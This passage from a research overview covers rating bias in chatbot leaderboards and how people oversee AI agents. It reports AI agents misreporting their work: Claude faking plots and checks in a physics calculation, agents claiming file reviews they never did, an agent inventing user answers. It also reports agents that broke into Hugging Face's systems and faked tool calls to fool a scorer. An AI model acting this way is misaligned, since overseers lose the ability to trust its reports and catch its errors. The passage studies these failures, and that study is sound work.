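| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings had no significant correlation with how well people did, whereas for the other chatbot the correlation was significant.

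This is one of the few remedies tested on people in a study that measured outcomes as well as opinions. But people tested only the finished chatbots. AI raters supplied all the training feedback, so it is unknown how well hindsight ratings from real people would work in training. The shopping task also suits the method, because each customer had one clear requirement and learned immediately whether the product met it.

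Many mistakes take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by seeing the consequences only up to step N. Suppose each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a single step ranges from r_min to r_max. Everything after step N can then change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, a rater who sees 10 steps could still miss up to 31 percent of the largest possible difference. After 50 steps, that maximum falls below half a percent. In the payroll example, a manager who waited for the first month's payslips would catch an ordinary overtime error, but not one that appears only at the end of the tax year.

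People also have to recognize a bad outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, perhaps because those users did not know they were wrong. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by telling every buyer whether the product met the requirement, which is much easier in a simulated shop than in most real conversations.

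## How length, formatting and citations sway votes on chatbot answers

Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models side by side and vote for the better one. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in 2023. It later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. Developers advertise their models' positions in its rankings.

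Most questions on the site have no answer key, so nobody can count how often voters accept a false answer. Researchers can still measure which features of an answer predict votes, and then examine whether those features are related to its quality.

### From votes to rankings

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after each vote and counts only votes from before that point. It turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that uses the same formula as reward models in RLHF. Instead of a score for each answer, it gives each AI model a single strength, θ, for everything the model writes:

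P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, then converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

A model may win votes partly because its answers are long and neatly formatted. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a correction for this:

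P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ·x)

Here x lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. γ gives the estimated effect of each feature on the vote, and γ·x is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its effect. The differences are relative, because 20 extra tokens change a short answer more than a long one. The relative length difference between answers of 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, while between answers of 520 and 500 tokens it is 0.02.

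Suppose two models, A and B, are equally strong, but A's answers are longer and have more bold text, so that γ·x is 0.25. A then wins σ(0.25), or about 56 percent, of the votes. The correction removes the lead of about 43 points that A would otherwise appear to have, so the two models tie.

The correction depends on models varying their style from one answer to the next. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, the votes between them could not show whether people liked the length or the model.

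When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang first applied the correction, length had the largest effect and formatting had a much smaller one. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts.

Arena still corrects for style in 2026, but not in every ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it went back to ranking search chatbots without the correction, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model already in the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.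 The correction for position is easier to justify than the one for length, since being on the left can't make an answer better.

### Bold text, length and waiting time

The most detailed recent study of formatting, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. It estimated the effect of each formatting feature alone and then of all of them together, before adding length and several measures of language. The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead on a feature.

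| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Raising the odds by 19 percent would turn an even contest into a 54 percent chance of winning. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, and an analysis of the votes cannot fully separate their effects. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable predictors. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect how specific an answer is, since technical terms also make vocabulary more varied.

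Very large differences in length go with lopsided votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking in which an answer won 20 percent of comparisons when 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor and 67 percent when 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw rates, so better models writing longer answers may explain some of the gap. Differences that large are also unusual, since the median answer in the French data was 691 tokens long.

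Other recent work finds a smaller effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in a set of human preferences as "consistent but modest." In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges mildly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 53.7 percent of about 149,000 comparisons.

Scale AI also found that people preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, although some other difference between fast and slow models could explain the result.

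### Citations that did not support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and cite the pages they find. Over seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes through a section of Chatbot Arena. As in the style correction, they added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. All else equal, an answer one unit longer on their normalized scale would get about 58 percent of votes, and an answer one unit ahead in citations would get about 55 percent.

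To check whether the citations supported the answers, an AI model split each answer in about 800 conversations into separate claims and compared each claim with the page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

An irrelevant citation was therefore associated with almost as many extra votes as a sound one. Voters have to open the page to tell them apart, and they probably don't do that often when comparing two chatbot answers. An unopened link can make an answer look well researched without helping voters judge whether the claim is true.

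In some of the "irrelevant" citations, the page was loosely related to the claim or the claim went slightly beyond its source, so even a careful reader might have accepted them. An AI model assigned the labels, although people checked a sample. Longer answers also have room for more citations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of citations.

Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the original voter 68 percent of the time, excluding ties. Chance would give 50 percent, so the voters were not simply clicking at random. They seemed to favor answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone asks about recent events.

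In another test, the researchers entered the same Gemini model with and without web search in the general section of the site, and hid the citations. Voters preferred the version with search 26 percent of the time and the one without it 28 percent, and called the rest ties. In the search section, where citations were visible, the version without search won 29 percent of its contests and lost 40 percent. Visible citations may have contributed to that loss, but people in the search section also asked more questions that needed current information, and the model faced different opponents there.

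### Confident wording and factual errors

Votes on these sites show only that a feature and a preference are correlated. An experiment can test whether the feature causes the preference by varying it. Hosking and colleagues did this with older models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers. Even when they were checking for factual errors, assertiveness distorted their judgment of how many an answer contained. The study also gave preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive.

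In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had AI write deliberately flawed answers, then asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A short answer can disappoint readers who wanted detail, but a grammatical mistake rarely does as much harm as a false statement.

Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

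### The version of Llama 4 in the rankings

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version," which the public could not download. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had disclosed in fine print that this version was "optimized for conversationality," according to a news report quoted in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (Tsai, 2025).

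LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to voters, and that LMArena was changing its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these contests were longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons.

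The version that people could download did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. AiNews reports that Meta told reporters it often experiments with different versions of a model, and Neowin reports that an executive denied manipulating the results.

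The gap between the two versions shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, since many may have enjoyed a friendlier chatbot. But the ranking misled people who took it as a measure of the model they could download, or of its accuracy.

LMArena's correction at the time covered length and formatting, but not emoji or tone. Very positive answers were beating neutral ones in 64 percent of votes. LMArena added emoji and tone to the correction later that month. The experimental Maverick then fell in the rankings, as did xAI's Grok-3, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

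Developers can also gain by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that this happened on the site. Even if the versions are equally good, the highest score will be partly luck. With ten such versions and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest would be about 15 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed some of the paper's figures, such as the share of openly available models in the rankings. Since September 2025, the site has marked the scores of models that voters tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

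### Testing the style correction

The correction improves a ranking if people vote for long answers merely because they are long, but makes it worse if the extra length is useful. In the invented example, A could have won its 56 percent of votes because its longer answers contained details that people needed, and the correction would still remove its 43-point lead. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem. A step-by-step explanation, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better.

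Loading time raises the same difficulty. When Scale AI corrected for it, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. The correction would be fair if voters were only impressed by the wait, but not if the extra time produced better answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether correcting the rankings brings them closer to results on tests of ability in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Scores on these tests depend mostly on correct answers, so removing a pure bias toward attractive presentation should increase the agreement, but the correction did not increase it. On the broadest measure, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and 0.635 after also correcting for length and language. Correcting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the six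 other tests, though each of these differences could be due to chance.

The 38 models in the comparison don't include two of the models that correction affects most. On the French site's public ranking in July 2026, switching on the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from people's existing beliefs about the models.

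The rankings also depend on which features are corrected for. Correcting the French votes for length and language as well as formatting moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48. Correcting for each additional feature may remove a bias or a real strength, and there is no natural point to stop adding features.

A correction can't remove the influence of a feature that nobody has measured. Suppose one chatbot invents a convincing quotation and another gives a true one, in answers of the same length and format. Every difference in x is zero, so if the invented quotation wins more votes, the formula rates the chatbot that invented it as stronger. Adding the number of citations to x would not help, because both answers have one, so someone would have to check the quotations.

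Formatting is easier to study because researchers can change it without changing the content. Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting in otherwise identical answers, and would also like to know whether formatting matters less as people see more of a model's work. In their data, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30 percent when people voted after one question, but by only 7 percent after a longer conversation. People may have relied less on appearance once they had more content to judge. But users chose whether to continue, so the conversations may have differed in other ways, and only a randomized trial could show what caused the drop. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

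## Faked plots and false completion reports from AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to judge days of work from a few plots and a summary, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena compares two answers that take a minute or two to read. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described this kind of supervision in a March 2026 article on Anthropic's website. He had supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation over two weeks in December 2025. The final paper was sound, but along the way Claude gave him doctored plots and checks that verified nothing.

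### A calculation about particle collisions

When electrons collide with their antiparticles, positrons, they produce a spray of other particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. It is 0 when all the particles fly out along a single line and 1 when they spread evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most 0.75, when they have equal energies and are 120 degrees apart, so any higher value requires at least four particles.

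Physicists usually predict such numbers by starting with a simple approximation and adding corrections. This breaks down at 0.75, where the simple approximation drops suddenly to zero and the next correction grows without limit. Physicists fix this with resummation, which adds up the most troublesome terms from all the corrections at once and turns the jump into a smooth curve. Schwartz chose this problem because physicists already understood the method and he was confident he could do the calculation himself.

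He gave Claude only written instructions. He did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to pass along work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks, summarizing each one. After three days, it had finished 65 tasks and a 20-page draft. Before he read the draft closely, the equations seemed right and the plots looked as he expected.

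### An uncertainty band with its largest part missing

Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots agreed instead of finding the errors that caused the mismatch. This came out when Schwartz questioned a term that seemed wrong, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem."

After a few more days of corrections, Claude found no further mistakes when he asked it to look for them. It also produced an attractive plot of the predicted curve with an uncertainty band. He had asked for the band to combine the uncertainties from the initial high-energy collision, the narrow jets of particles that emerge from it, and the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had left out the collision uncertainty because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

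Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the three sources contribute independent errors of 10, 5 and 3 percent. Independent errors combine through their squares:

√(10² + 5² + 3²) ≈ 11.6 percent

Without the largest source, the total is

√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 percent

Dropping the 10 percent error halves the band, whereas dropping the 3 percent error would only narrow it to about 11.2 percent. An experimental result 8 percent away from the prediction would agree with the theory under the full band but would seem to contradict it under the halved band, and physicists might look for an explanation of a conflict that didn't exist.

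According to Schwartz, the correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one, so nobody could have caught the fake from the picture alone. A reader would have had to ask which sources of uncertainty the band included and check the code that drew it.

### Verification that verified nothing

Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas gave the right answers in simpler cases. Claude wrote several "verification" documents, but they contained coefficients that were not in the paper. When he objected, Claude pointed to a passage in which the coefficients "are constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition. Coefficients constructed this way satisfy the condition whether or not the formula is right.

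Claude's code had a similar fault. It replaced a complicated formula with a known result multiplied by a correction factor. A test that set the factor to 1 would have passed even if the correction was wrong, because multiplying by 1 gives back the known result.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which divides the calculation into separate parts for the collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Everything later in the paper depends on this formula. In a draft dated December 22, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (Schwartz, 2025), Claude reported that two ways of calculating one quantity agreed, and called this "a nontrivial check of the factorization formula." Schwartz reviewed a later draft and found that the formula was wrong. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it.

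He had missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm the error. Correcting it was much easier. He told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new formula for them from first principles, which it did.

### Checks that found real errors

The checks that worked compared Claude's results with something Claude had not adjusted. In certain limits, for example, the formula must reproduce a known answer. The prediction also must not depend on an energy scale that the physicist picks for convenience. Claude did not know which of these standard checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude ran it in about five minutes. Each check exposed errors in the equations or the code.

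Redoing a derivation from scratch also helped. The draft stated without proof that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in direct proportion to its energy. When Schwartz had Claude derive the relationship, Claude found that the change depends on the square of the radiation's sideways momentum.

He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught one another's mistakes, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, and a stray log(4π) remained in the result.

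Agreement among several models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of error 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they fail on the same cases, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second and third models will catch nothing the first one missed.

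Asking the same model to check again also had limited value. Claude tended to stop looking after finding one error, so Schwartz learned to repeat the request until it found no new ones. But Claude had also reported finding no errors while the central formula was still wrong.

The published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), contains a new factorization formula and tests the formula's predictions against simulated collisions. Schwartz takes full responsibility for the paper and reports that other physicists are using it. He estimates the work would have taken him three to five months without AI. This is one expert's account of one project, and newer models have since replaced the one he used. He did not count how many of Claude's plots were genuine. His success also depended on knowing the subject well enough to do the calculation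 himself.

### Checking completion reports against tool records

To measure how often agents misreport their work, researchers need a record of what the agents did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that uses such records to find overclaims. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's record shows it did not do. An agent can overclaim without intending to deceive anyone, and even if the work it delivers is good.

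The researchers gave agents five tasks, each of which required reviewing 100 to 519 files and writing a short report. Three tasks concerned software: a security audit, a review of computing infrastructure and a decision about whether a payments program was ready for release. The other two were checking mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks of work. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. They made sure all the files for a task fit in each leading model's working memory, and they asked the agents to explain what their reviews had covered.

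The researchers recorded every command an agent gave its tools and everything the tools returned. They had already identified the lines that appeared in only one file, and they counted a file as opened if the tools returned even one of its unique lines. Listing the file's name was not enough. The count included files read by subagents, which are helpers to which an agent hands part of a job. The rule was generous, because an agent might have seen only part of a file that counted as opened.

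An AI model then compared each agent's report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had admitted skipping files, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, the model gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of the reports.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs between them. The results were as follows:

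| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs, and 80.4 percent of those runs ended in a misleading report, or about 55 percent of all runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read all 221 files and that this was "not a sample," but it had left 46 unopened, including the one with the defect it missed.

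Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules," but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had left 85 unopened. In runs where it left files unopened, Claude Opus 5 made a false claim 59 percent of the time and never simply failed to mention the unopened files. Grok-4.6, from Elon Musk's AI company, made a false claim in only 10 percent of such runs but failed to mention the unopened files in 66 percent. A test that counted only false statements would have made Grok's reports look much more trustworthy than they were.

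Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The extra misses came from unread lines rather than from the claims themselves, since agents reported 83 percent of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2 percent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. The mix of tasks differed between these groups, so the 1.8 ratio is only approximate.

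In another experiment, with 1,200 runs and six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents in some runs and forbade it in others. Requiring subagents raised the share of defects reported from 50 to 70 percent. But among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 percent, and the researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. Users would still have been better off with subagents. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46 to about 31 percent of all runs.

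These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed long, tedious tasks partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model, or Anthropic's models generally, look worse.

### Misreporting in ordinary coding sessions

Two studies looked at real programming work instead. The research organization Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI agents, analyzed about 8,600 sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. Transluce used an AI model to look for overselling, which it defines as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. A second model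 challenged each case that the first rated severe.

The judge found some overselling in 34.7 percent of the public sessions and 5.7 percent of Transluce's own. It rated the overselling severe in 1.8 percent of the public sessions, or roughly 86 of 4,788, and in 0.1 percent of Transluce's own.

Most of the gap between 34.7 and 1.8 percent comes from the definition of "severe." To count as severe, overselling had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into a live product. Much of the other overselling was mild. In one example, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar as "verified working" when it had installed the code but could not log in to see the page. The user could check the link at a glance.

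In a severe case, an agent was meant to interview the user about a software project, but its broken question tool returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved a list of the user's supposed decisions for other agents to follow.

Transluce did not test why its own sessions had so much less overselling than the public ones. Its staff may give agents clearer instructions or different work. Teams also differ in whether they let agents change a live product without review, which affects how often a false report has serious consequences. A few users can strongly affect the rates in the public sessions. In the same study, one person's sessions contained almost half of the severe cases of a related problem, agents evading checks on their work. About 78 percent of the public sessions in the overselling analysis used Claude Opus 4.6, so the results are weak evidence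 about other models.

The other study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat. It counted only problems that developers objected to during the conversation, so it left out every false report that a developer believed or silently corrected. Of the 16,118 problems it found, 22.6 percent involved an agent misreporting its own work, or about 18 cases for every 100 sessions. Problems of all kinds became less common over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

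These studies give very different rates because they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, among all runs | 55% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, among runs with unopened files | 80.4% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
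| Transluce, own sessions | Sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting, among problems developers objected to | 22.6% |

Unfinished work that an agent doesn't mention is also harder to find in ordinary sessions. Transluce explains that finding it requires checking the whole transcript for something that never happened. Smyth and colleagues could find it reliably because they knew in advance which files each task involved.

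### Training that rewards apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had described the same pattern in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He called it "apparent-success-seeking," a general tendency to make work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it well. He based this description mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often for long tasks that were hard to check, and he expected the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming.

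In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Claude to change how a program handled several jobs at once. Claude wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, Claude presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, Claude said it had not.

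He thinks the main cause is training in which the grader cannot easily tell good work from work that only looks good. The model then gets as much reward for skipping a difficult part without mentioning it as for finishing the job. The robot hand learned to block the camera in a similar way, and the theory by Lang and colleagues describes the same incentive to hide failures.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce overclaiming. The grader may have rewarded convincing reports of work the agent had not done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had. If the first explanation is right, developers should let the grader see the tool records. If the second is right, they would also need longer and more tedious tasks, which agents are more likely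 to stop early.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The training may still have helped, but nobody has published results on this test for the same models without it. Smyth and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiment can't show what caused the overclaiming.

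### Carelessness or intent

Some false reports look more like carelessness. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, it sometimes approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change. It seemed to have recognized a familiar argument and described the usual version instead of the one in the file. Claude's mistake with the factorization formula was similar.

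Carelessness is a weaker explanation when an agent opens one file and reports reading 240. More capable models should make fewer careless mistakes, but when they left files unopened, they were no less likely to mislead than less capable models. If carelessness were the only cause, agents should also sometimes report doing less than they did. Smyth and colleagues did not look for such cases, but their records could be used to do so.

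Evidence that an agent intended to deceive is hard to interpret. In one session that Transluce published, an agent updating a set of software tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick and did not mention the removal. The agent had the information it needed to report accurately, but this does not prove that it meant to deceive the user, since it may have considered the missing test a minor detail.

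An agent's confession doesn't prove that it meant to deceive. Schwartz wrote that Claude had faked results "hoping I wouldn't notice," and Claude told him at one point that it had "cheated." But he also found that, under pressure, Claude eventually gave whatever answer he seemed to want, and a confession may be another such answer. Greenblatt doubts that Claude Opus 4.5 has much insight into its own motives. He has not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie, and suspects that their false reports come from a mixture of learned habits and self-serving reasoning.

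Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluator METR into OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Checking an agent's report against its tool records would also fail if the agent faked its tool calls. An overseer who relies on those records therefore needs them written and stored by software the agent cannot alter. Authentic records could show that an agent never opened a file, but they would not by themselves have exposed the error in Claude's physics calculation, because Claude really did carry it out. Finding that error took someone who knew what the answer should look like in simpler cases.

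## People checking agents' action logs, screenshots and passing tests

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe three studies of how well people notice misleading reports from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

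In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes for tuna appetizers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could correct the agent, take over the browser or try again. Even so, 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

The faulty pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The interface showed the browser live next to the log, so the participant could have counted the items.

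In the aquarium task, many errors came from the agent's assumptions. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants realized this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

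Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose these tasks partly because the agent sometimes got them wrong, and the participants had never used Magentic-UI. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often people miss mistakes in everyday use.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A paragraph explained the answer, with citations linking its statements to screenshots. A checklist showed the agent's assumptions and the answer's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had completed. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct.

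| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so the best and worst displays were only six judgments apart. Each display also had its own tasks, and the errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to find. Scoring differed too, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for both of the wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. When people had the checklist, they also took the longest and consulted the full log more often, which may have helped them as much as the checklist did.

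Going by their explanations, half of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process.

This reassured people because a summary of the process mainly lets a reviewer check the plan, but many of the errors arose in carrying it out. A sensible plan for the aquarium task is to look up the price of annual passes and daily tickets, multiply the daily total by four, and subtract. A flowchart of those steps could look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it, so a reviewer who asks "Would I have done it this way?" will answer yes in both cases.

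Participants also used the agent's process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One noticed that the agent had skipped a required check on whether the people who reviewed its recommended hikes had children. Several participants struggled with the citations and the checklist because they couldn't tell how the pieces of evidence fitted together.

Developers take the same shortcut in their own work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, in the summer of 2025. When participants reviewed an agent's work, they relied heavily on its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, perhaps because they mostly gave agents small tasks and saw little need to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

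### A faster interface that also raised confidence

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

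The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages for the two interfaces, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The difference is −41 seconds, the standard deviation is about 62 and J is about 0.97, so g is −0.65. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

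| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few people, all three estimates are imprecise. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have helped people find errors faster. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgments by one person as if they came from different people.

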